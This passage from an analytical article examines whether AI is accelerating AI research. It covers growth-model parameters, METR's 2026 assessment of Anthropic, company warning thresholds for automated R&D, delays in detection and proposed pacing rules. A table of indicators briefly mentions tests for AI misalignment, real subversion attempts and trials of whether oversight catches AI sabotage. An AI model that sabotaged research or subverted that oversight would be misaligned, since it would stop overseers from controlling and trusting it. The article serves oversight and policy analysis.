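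The estimate of u starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent and studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. By the time models had improved by 16 ECI points, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread evenly, that is 9 percent per point. On these figures, the gain is still too small for the loop to sustain itself.

Yet Epoch AI's best guess for yearly progress was tenfold rather than threefold. The calculation in the table is new, but it uses the formula of Cunningham and colleagues. It also keeps their assumptions that research effort triples each year, that one ECI point takes the same increase in efficiency as in compute, and that the productivity gain built up evenly over 16 points. The last two columns give the left side of the condition for the reported fourfold gain and for a twofold gain.

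| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | u needed | Fourfold productivity gain | Twofold productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 0.68 | 23% | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

If progress is tenfold a year, the threshold falls to about 7 percent and the conclusion reverses. The reversal occurs at roughly sevenfold progress a year, well within Epoch AI's interval of 2 to 50.

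The reversed conclusion is no more certain than the original one. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. With tenfold progress, the condition fails again if the true gain was below about 3.2-fold. It also fails if research effort grew more than about 3.7-fold a year, which is possible now that companies spend much more on running AI for research. If part of the tenfold progress came from scale, r on fixed chips would be lower than 2.1.

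Averaging over 16 points could understate the recent value. If productivity rose only from 1 to 1.5 over the first ten points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last six, the average would still be 9 percent per point, but the recent value would be about 18 percent, enough for self-sustaining acceleration even with threefold yearly progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect u to be rising. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say that the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part.

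This effect may also need more than one parameter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways better technology helps research: each chip does more research work, and fewer tasks remain that only people can do. The paper gives each its own elasticity but leaves experiment compute to later work.

A company's budget offers another way to estimate u. According to older studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite, one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the same AI. If the company divides its budget sensibly, u is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. For u to reach 15 percent, the share would have to be at least half. If r is 2.1, a quarter could be enough. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.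 That share can't have started above 1 percent, but outsiders can't tell how close it is to those levels without today's figure.

### What companies could publish

Companies already hold much of the missing data in their accounts and training records. The wish list that Cunningham and colleagues drew up includes these items:

| What a company could publish | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
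| Training compute of models since 2024, including compute used after pretraining | Yearly growth in efficiency |
| Efficiency gains measured at several sizes of training run | How far progress depends on scale |
| Research staff, with researchers and engineers counted separately | Growth in research effort |
| Spending on experiments, year by year | Growth in research effort, and how scarce experiments are |
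| Spending on running AI for research | Growth in research effort, and the value of u |
| Total research spending, with an index of what its inputs cost | A check on growth in research effort |
| Results of AI systems on real training problems | AI's own contribution to research |
| Trials that give staff models of different capability | The value of u |

Data on spending to run AI for research would probably help most, because they bear on both r and u. Trials would disrupt a company more, since it would have to keep its best model from some of its staff for a while.

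Some of these figures would be useful to competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to report such data in a standard form to officials and outside auditors. Companies would not have to publish it. They point out that existing reporting rules either don't properly cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report.

The figures will also be harder to interpret later. Dividing growth in efficiency by growth in effort gives r only while both grow steadily, which they would stop doing if progress accelerated. If AI does a growing share of the research and nobody counts its work as effort, measured r will rise even though ideas are no easier to find. A company that starts recording its spending on AI research only after progress has sped up will have no earlier figures for comparison.

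## What has been observed inside AI companies

AI companies keep private most of the data needed to estimate these parameters precisely, but in 2026 Anthropic let outsiders examine some of it. The resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is probably the most direct public evidence on whether the feedback loop is already speeding up progress, though readers have to take much of it on trust.

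### What METR could see

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

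The benchmark scores covered models that Anthropic had not released. METR worked from records and interviews and, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, neither asked for nor received access to those models. It learned when models became available to most employees. In simulating the feedback loop, that date matters more than the public launch, because employees can use a model to help build its successor as soon as they have it.

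Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would be useful to modellers. Publishing everything might still not have settled the matter, because METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive.

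The work also depended on Anthropic's continued consent. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work.

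### About twice the earlier pace

Most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a way to check the result, and choosing which research to do next often lacks both. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before, which is a broader claim than METR's.

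The part of the evidence that readers can examine is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Analysis | Later pace relative to earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
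| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 95 percent interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. A composite score has no natural unit, so whether a new model is two or four points better than the last depends on how much harder the analyst assumes the newly solved tasks are. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the scores alone can't rule out an acceleration of only 10 percent.

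METR gives two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the acceleration an artefact, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a period before late 2025, which makes any later rise look steeper, and its strongest models now solve so much of the benchmarks that the remaining tasks measure progress poorly.

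The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before. Epoch AI found that the best score on the public index began to grow 90 percent faster in April 2024, about when companies turned to reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem before answering. AI contributed much less to research then, so a new training method can apparently produce a change of this size by itself. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so almost all of it falls after that change. In a longer analysis, Epoch AI cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

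### How much of it AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, had raised the possibility that the model's large jump in capability came from unusually high compute and that later models would return to a slower pace. Based on scores from newer internal models, METR thought a lasting change was more likely than a single jump.

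Other causes are harder to exclude. METR thinks factors besides AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind the 80 percent figure, so outsiders can't judge whether 60 percent would have been as defensible.

In an interview, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers saw "signs of life". METR was therefore looking mostly at an early form of RSI, in which people choose the experiments and AI makes each one quicker to set up. Even so, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would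 prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What the companies count

The companies' own figures have risen much faster than the benchmark scores. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The news outlet Infobae reported in October that Anthropic's securities filing put Claude's share above 90 percent in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter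 at more than 45 times the 2024 level. If both figures count the same thing, code output per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. METR has published nothing to suggest that research output grew by as much.

Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. But the share of tasks automated is a poor guide to AI's share of progress if the last tasks to be automated are the ones that delay all the others.

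OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute used for AI coding rose 100-fold in six months. This figure measures an input to research, and it is good evidence that OpenAI finds AI agents worth the compute they use. But chips running agents can't run experiments at the same time, so where experiments are scarce, the lost experiments offset part of the gain from AI labour.

Tests on narrower tasks come closer to research itself. At each release, Anthropic asks its new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. Two human researchers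 had closed 23 percent in about a week. But people chose the problem and the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

To test its models' judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction and asked the models what to do next. A separate Claude that could see how the session ended then compared each model's choice with the researcher's. It rated the choice of the best model of November 2025 as better 51 percent of the time, and that of Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time. Since Anthropic picked moments when a person had chosen badly, the trend between models is more informative than the comparison with people. That trend matters for the AI Futures Model, where AI's research taste largely determines how long takeoff lasts.

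### Why more code need not mean faster research

Counting lines of code treats longer code as more output, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When code takes less effort to write, people also take on jobs they would otherwise have left undone. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably not have assigned an engineer to this for four years, so the fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

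Asking people how much faster they work has other problems. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. In informal staff polls on Slack in October, the average answer for the best internal model was twelve times as much. METR treated the Slack votes as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. People may also misjudge their own speed. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by about as much.

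Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain as one where the company would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but getting four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, from every technical employee for each hour that passes. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that point. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before the Mythos announcement, estimated that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6.

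Even a real gain in labour produces a smaller gain in overall progress. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) gives the example of the physicists at Los Alamos, who would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) offers rough numbers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

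Cotra works backwards from the twofold pace. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. After allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, Cotra estimates a labour gain of about four to nine times.

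The same steps also work forwards. In this table, labour and experiments matter equally, and algorithms supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress:

| Gain in research labour | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 to 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.9 to 2.2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 to 2.6 times |

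So the twelvefold gain that staff reported and the twofold pace that METR estimated are closer than they look. Cotra raises the labour gain needed today to perhaps tenfold, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, and notes that this fits the Slack polls well. The match is only weak support for either number, because the polls were taken by emoji and the exponent is assumed. If labour has a weight of one third, as Ho and Whitfill suggest, a twelvefold gain speeds up overall progress only 1.6 to 1.9 times.

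### A test for a simulation

The AI Futures Project checked its model against METR's figures. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI by itself had made progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate, which is about 1 plus 80 percent of the rise from 1 to 1.9. They estimate that this is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 percent, even with the inputs of Daniel Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of the group. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of only 1.15 to 1.3.

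The measurement might be wrong rather than the model. Suppose the true pace were 1.3 times the old one, which would not have surprised METR. If AI caused 80 percent of that rise, the AI-caused speed-up would be 1.24 times, and the model's error would be much smaller. Lifland and colleagues took METR's central figures as given and worked out what would follow.

They left the equations and the ranges of the parameters alone, and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. This is a standard way of updating a simulation on new evidence. Of ten thousand runs with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 400 would have reached that speed-up in time. The runs that pass then supply the forecast for what comes next. Lifland and colleagues also made several simpler extrapolations, mostly without any feedback from further automation. All the dates are for the Superhuman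 AI Researcher (SAR), which can do all of AI research:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 (median) |
| Filtered model, with a 1.2-fold speed-up in May as well | later than February |
| AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Rising research gain per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's reported levels of automation | late 2027 |
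| Self-reported gains in labour | mid-2028 |

The second row is a little surprising because its extra condition removes some of the most extreme runs. Most runs that reach 1.7 by November are accelerating even faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

After weighing this evidence, all the forecasters expected SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They gave top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo had earlier forecast a 50 percent chance of SAR before 2029. The different methods roughly agree, but nearly all of them depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

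Filtering is also less reliable when so few runs survive, because it assumes that the equations are right and the real parameter values are unusual. In the typical surviving run, AI's research taste had already matched the median researcher's by September 2026, which is one reason SAR follows so quickly. If the real speed-up came from somewhere else, those runs match the measured pace for the wrong reason, and their dates are probably too early.

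Lifland and colleagues looked at parameter and structural changes that might explain the miss, but they call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidates is that systems just short of the Automated Coder may add surprisingly little to coding in the model, because the last few tasks that people still do can delay all the rest. If companies can work around those tasks, a large speed-up would come before the Automated Coder. That early speed-up would fit what Anthropic's researchers told METR about cheaper experiments. It would also be a reason to expect later dates than the filtered model gives, since fast coding doesn't imply good research taste.

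### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Six weeks before METR published, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepted in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI already helps to improve itself, but calculated that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam argued that real research is harder than benchmarks and that impressive AI figures translate into sharply diminishing returns. Naam added that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration, but conceded that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

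METR's result is most relevant to that last observation. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The internal models make that hard to argue. Some sceptics have changed their views. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) cites METR among the reasons for now expecting superintelligence by 2030, after thinking earlier in the year that it was probably most of a decade away.

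METR compared the slope before October 2025 with the slope after, which can show that the pace increased but not whether it is still rising. Anthropic was also hiring and adding chips throughout, so the comparison can't show whether progress would keep speeding up without more staff or chips, as self-sustaining acceleration requires.

A loop well below the threshold can double the pace of research. Let outside inputs such as staff and chips add n percent a year to research effort, and let each 1 percent of algorithmic efficiency add another s percent through better AI. Jones's equation, with constant values, then settles at

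growth in efficiency = r · n / (1 − k), where k = r · s

The strength of the loop is k, and acceleration sustains itself only if k is above 1. With no feedback, efficiency grows by r · n. At a strength of 0.5 it grows twice as fast, indefinitely, with no tendency to speed up further. The last column again assumes that algorithms supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress:

| Strength of the loop, k | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
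|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times | 1.1 to 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times | 5.5 to 7 times |

Naam's estimate corresponds to a loop strength between 0.1 and 0.2, which would barely show up in benchmark scores. The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred corresponds to a strength between 0.51 and 0.58. This is close to the 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration gave for a fourfold gain in productivity, though the match may be a coincidence. On these two higher estimates, Naam is still right that the loop does not sustain itself, but it would need to become only about twice as strong to do so, rather than the five to ten times that his estimate implies.

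However, the pace may not have had time to settle. A sudden increase in AI labour pushes progress above its long-run rate until the easier ideas run out, which would make the feedback loop look stronger than it is. If the feedback has only just begun to build up, the loop would look weaker than it is. Cotra argues that over the next few years AI's contribution will have to keep growing just to hold the pace at double, because ideas keep getting harder to find and Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before. Naam uses the same premise as a reason to doubt that progress will speed up, while Cotra sees it as a reason to think that AI's contribution is already very large.

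While k is below 1, algorithmic progress still depends on the growth of outside inputs. Halving that growth would eventually halve the growth in algorithmic efficiency, even with the feedback included. How long k stays below 1 depends partly on r. If AI only adds more labour of the same quality, s can't exceed 1, so k can't exceed r. With r at 0.8, algorithms would improve five times as fast after full automation as they would with no feedback, and slower growth in the supply of chips would still slow that improvement proportionally.

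## Whether a warning threshold would be noticed in time

Somebody has to decide whether and when to slow the growth of chips or lengthen the gap between models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each tried to prepare for that decision by describing how much automation of AI research would call for stronger precautions. Each company wrote its own thresholds and mostly judges for itself whether it has reached them.

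### What the companies look for

The current definitions are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind. OpenAI's document dates from April 2025, but in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In shortened form, the thresholds are:

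| Company | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or progress is twice as fast as before, plausibly in large part because of AI | Work on stronger security, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests; outside review if the public risk report is heavily redacted |
| OpenAI (High) | Same effect as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
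| OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google (acceleration) | Use of AI has sped up progress substantially beyond historical rates | Stronger security; a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
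| Google (automation) | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | The same safety case, and a recommendation that the whole field adopt still stronger security |

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Google doesn't put a number on "substantially".

Anthropic's pace test requires progress itself to double in pace, so doubling researchers' productivity doesn't count. If compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, effective compute rises ninefold, and at double the pace it would rise 81-fold. The baseline is the fastest pace Anthropic sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

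Only OpenAI's Critical threshold triggers a halt in development. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has never defined the safeguards that would allow development to resume. It adds that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. Google lets development continue after either of its thresholds is reached. Anthropic promises to delay development if necessary, but only when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

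### The August 2026 report

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The public version of its August 2026 report described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic wrote that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. The company also described an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it didn't plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

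METR read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in that version implied a 1.97-fold speed-up, so it thought "roughly two" was more informative than "less than two".

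In its review, published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The public learned this sixteen weeks after July 15. Cotra concluded from METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's pace that the company had crossed the threshold. That same week, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

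The public statement accurately summarized the central estimate. But it left out the information most important for a warning system, which is how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

The rules are also somewhat circular. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if the company both concludes that a model has crossed the threshold and significantly redacts the report. Whether a review is compulsory therefore depends on the judgement that most needs checking. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at Anthropic, can ask for a review anyway, but The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that it hadn't. METR could review the August report because Anthropic chose to share it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that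 they still rely largely on self-reporting.

### The earlier review

METR had also accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report but rejected much of the argument for it. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. Because the model had saturated most of the relevant tests, the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

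METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the employee survey was weak evidence. The lowest available answer was a less than 50 percent chance that Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher within three months, so an employee who thought the chance was 45 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Five employees first gave higher answers. After Anthropic contacted them, four changed to the lowest answer and one never directly answered the question.

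METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran and analysed all the experiments and people only set the direction. Anthropic's August report at least addressed the right question, which was the pace of progress.

METR supported the February conclusion mainly because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. Opus 4.6 had also been in public use for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a dangerous field of research. That kind of reassurance doesn't exist for a model that only Anthropic's staff can use. The review was out of date when it appeared in May because it didn't cover Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already announced.

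### Where the time goes

Measurement causes some of the delay. One new model is too little evidence of a trend, so analysts average the pace of progress over a period. When progress is speeding up, that average is lower than the current pace. Suppose the pace is steady at first and then starts to double every six months. A six-month average reaches twice the old pace about three months after the true pace does, when the true pace is already 2.8 times the old one. A twelve-month average takes more than five months to catch up, and by then the true pace is 3.7 times the old one.

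Outsiders are further behind because they see only released models. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from about six weeks before METR's assessment, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. METR's main estimate, which included the newest internal models, was 1.9. Redactions still keep outsiders from checking much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

The reporting schedule can also cause delays. A risk report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next one may come six months later. A model that crossed the threshold just after one report's cut-off date could stay out of the reports for seven months. Anthropic has promised to publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but no rule limits how long it can take to make that determination.

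### What six months of delay costs

Let the acceleration factor, the current pace of progress divided by the earlier pace, reach 2 on some date and keep doubling every six months. It takes three months for anyone to establish that this has happened and three more to decide what to do. After *t* months the factor is

a(t) = 2 · 2^(t/6)

It is 2.8 when people notice and 4 when they act. Adding up the progress over those six months gives 17 months' worth at the old pace, seven before anyone notices and ten while they decide. The result depends on how fast the factor grows:

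| Acceleration factor doubles every | Factor when noticed | Factor when people act | Progress during the delay, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| never (stays at 2) | 2 | 2 | 12 months |
| 12 months | 2.4 | 2.8 | 14 months |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 4 | 17 months |
| 3 months | 4 | 8 | 26 months |

Even if progress stops accelerating, a year's worth of progress at the old pace happens during the delay. In the actual case, if Anthropic was moving at twice the old pace from July 15 to November 5, it made more than seven months' worth of progress before METR's finding came out, which was only that a crossing was plausible.

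Cutting three months from either stage would reduce the 17 months to seven. Deciding faster is probably easier than measuring faster, because a company or government can decide how to respond before the warning comes.

The alarm could also be set to go off earlier. But if the acceleration factor doubles every six months and people need six months to respond, an alarm meant to produce action at a factor of 2 has to go off at a factor of 1, before any acceleration. If people need only three months, it has to go off at 1.4.

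### Indicators that might give earlier notice

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 indicators of how far companies have automated AI research, how fast AI is progressing and how well people can still oversee the work. They didn't design the indicators to feed growth models, but most of them correspond to a parameter:

| Indicator | What it would inform |
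|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks, such as replicating papers and choosing ideas | Share of research that AI can do; AI's research taste |
| Performance of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | How well AI labour replaces human labour |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Growth in algorithmic efficiency, needed to estimate r |
| Staff surveys on productivity | Gain in research productivity per ECI point, u |
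| How researchers spend their time | Which human tasks could become bottlenecks |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Growth in human research labour |
| How a company divides its compute among research activities | Experiment compute, and the share used to run AI |
| Compute's share of research spending | Relative weights of compute and labour |
| Share of AI-produced work with defects, by level of oversight | Operational closure, the part of a gain that reaches a successor |
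| AI's role in high-stakes decisions; actions AI may take without approval (two indicators) | AI's share of research judgement; how often work waits for people |
| Misalignment tests, real attempts at subversion, and trials of whether oversight catches sabotage (three indicators) | Hazard, the monthly chance of a catastrophe |

Of the 14 indicators, Chan and colleagues think headcount, the division of compute and compute's share of spending would be fairly easy for companies to track, and that outsiders could estimate the first two from public sources. Tracking defects by level of oversight would take much more work, but it may be the only indicator that bears directly on closure. None of the indicators measures generation time, which Ord wants companies to report.

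*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* criticises such measures as lagging proxies and asks what value of any of them would indicate excessive risk. Chan and colleagues do regard AI's scores on research tasks as a leading indicator, because a model can pass a test before a company has reorganised its research around that model. But tests stop being informative once models solve nearly all of the tasks, which had already happened to Anthropic's clearest evaluations by August. The question of what value would indicate excessive risk is harder to answer. For example, a rise in compute's share of spending from 60 to 70 percent doesn't call for any particular response unless someone has a model that connects the rise to an outcome.

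### Capability, pace or feedback

A capability threshold can in principle give the earliest warning, since a company can test a model before using it. But the thresholds now in force mostly describe very advanced systems, such as one that could replace the whole research staff. As METR objected in May, progress could accelerate dramatically well before such systems exist.

The pace of progress is closer to what people need to know, but it can be measured only after the fact. OpenAI's fivefold test is especially late. If it used the same baseline as the example above, the pace would reach five times the baseline about eight months after it had doubled. If "several months" means three, the test would be met eleven months after the doubling, when progress would be seven times as fast as the baseline. OpenAI would have to rely on its other test, the superhuman research scientist, for any earlier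 warning.

Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI's help with research. An alarm based on pace alone and set at 1.4 would almost certainly have gone off in 2024, when reasoning models sped up benchmark progress with little help from AI in developing them. Anthropic's requirement that AI plausibly explain much of the speed-up guards against such false alarms, but outsiders can't follow the argument about causes while the evidence is redacted.

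None of the three companies has a threshold for the strength of the feedback loop. Available calibrations are rough, and they suggest the loop could be at a third of its critical strength or already past it. In Burtsev's model, a company can pass the critical strength with no visible break in its progress. An estimate of feedback strength may be more useful for choosing a response than for triggering one, because slower growth in chips slows software progress proportionally only while the loop is below critical strength.

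False alarms are the main argument against setting any of these thresholds low. Halting development for no reason would cost a company revenue and perhaps its lead, delay useful products, and make people slower to believe the next warning. The risk depends on how noisy the measurement is. The 95 percent interval around METR's main estimate ran from 1.5 to 2.8. If errors are always of about that proportional size and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a single measurement sets off the alarm this often:

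| True acceleration factor | Alarm set at 1.4 | Alarm set at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | almost never |
| 1.2 | 17% | almost never |
| 1.7 | 89% | 15% |
| 2 | 99% | 50% |
| 2.5 | almost always | 92% |

An alarm set exactly at the level that worries people misses that level half the time. Setting the alarm at 1.4 nearly eliminates those misses, and false alarms are still rare when nothing has changed. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the interval doesn't cover disagreements about how to score harder tasks, and because repeated measurements give more chances for a false alarm.

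OpenAI has already used a more cautious standard for a different risk. When it concluded that it couldn't rule out that a model had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, it announced this within about a day. Applied to Anthropic's twofold threshold, with the same measurement error, this standard would trigger at about 1.5. The statement in Anthropic's private report that it was plausibly above two would have counted as a crossing in August.

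A lower warning threshold is easier to accept if the first response is undemanding. Anthropic's policy says that earlier thresholds with less demanding precautions may be sensible, though it doesn't set any. At 1.4, a company might have to give an outside reviewer its unredacted data within a few days, which would be a small burden if the alarm was false. The company could wait for stronger evidence before halting, and prepare for a halt in the meantime.

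## Simulated pauses, risk ceilings and compute rules

A warning is useful only if someone has a response ready. Since the summer of 2026, several groups have proposed responses, mostly under the name "pacing", which means delaying when AI reaches a given capability. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) simulated six such rules for one developer, from the Automated Coder stage, when AI can do all the coding, to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

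### The proposals behind the rules

The rules come mostly from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which the group wrote in about a week in August 2026. It offers the US government four options:

1. Pause all improvement of frontier models, for example by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers.
2. Set minimum shares of compute, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research.
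3. Let companies use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Cap the risk each company may run, for example at a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors.

Because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, the second option would require companies to publish nearly everything they produce with their safety compute. A company that secretly used this compute to make its models stronger would fund all of the work itself but share the benefit with its competitors.

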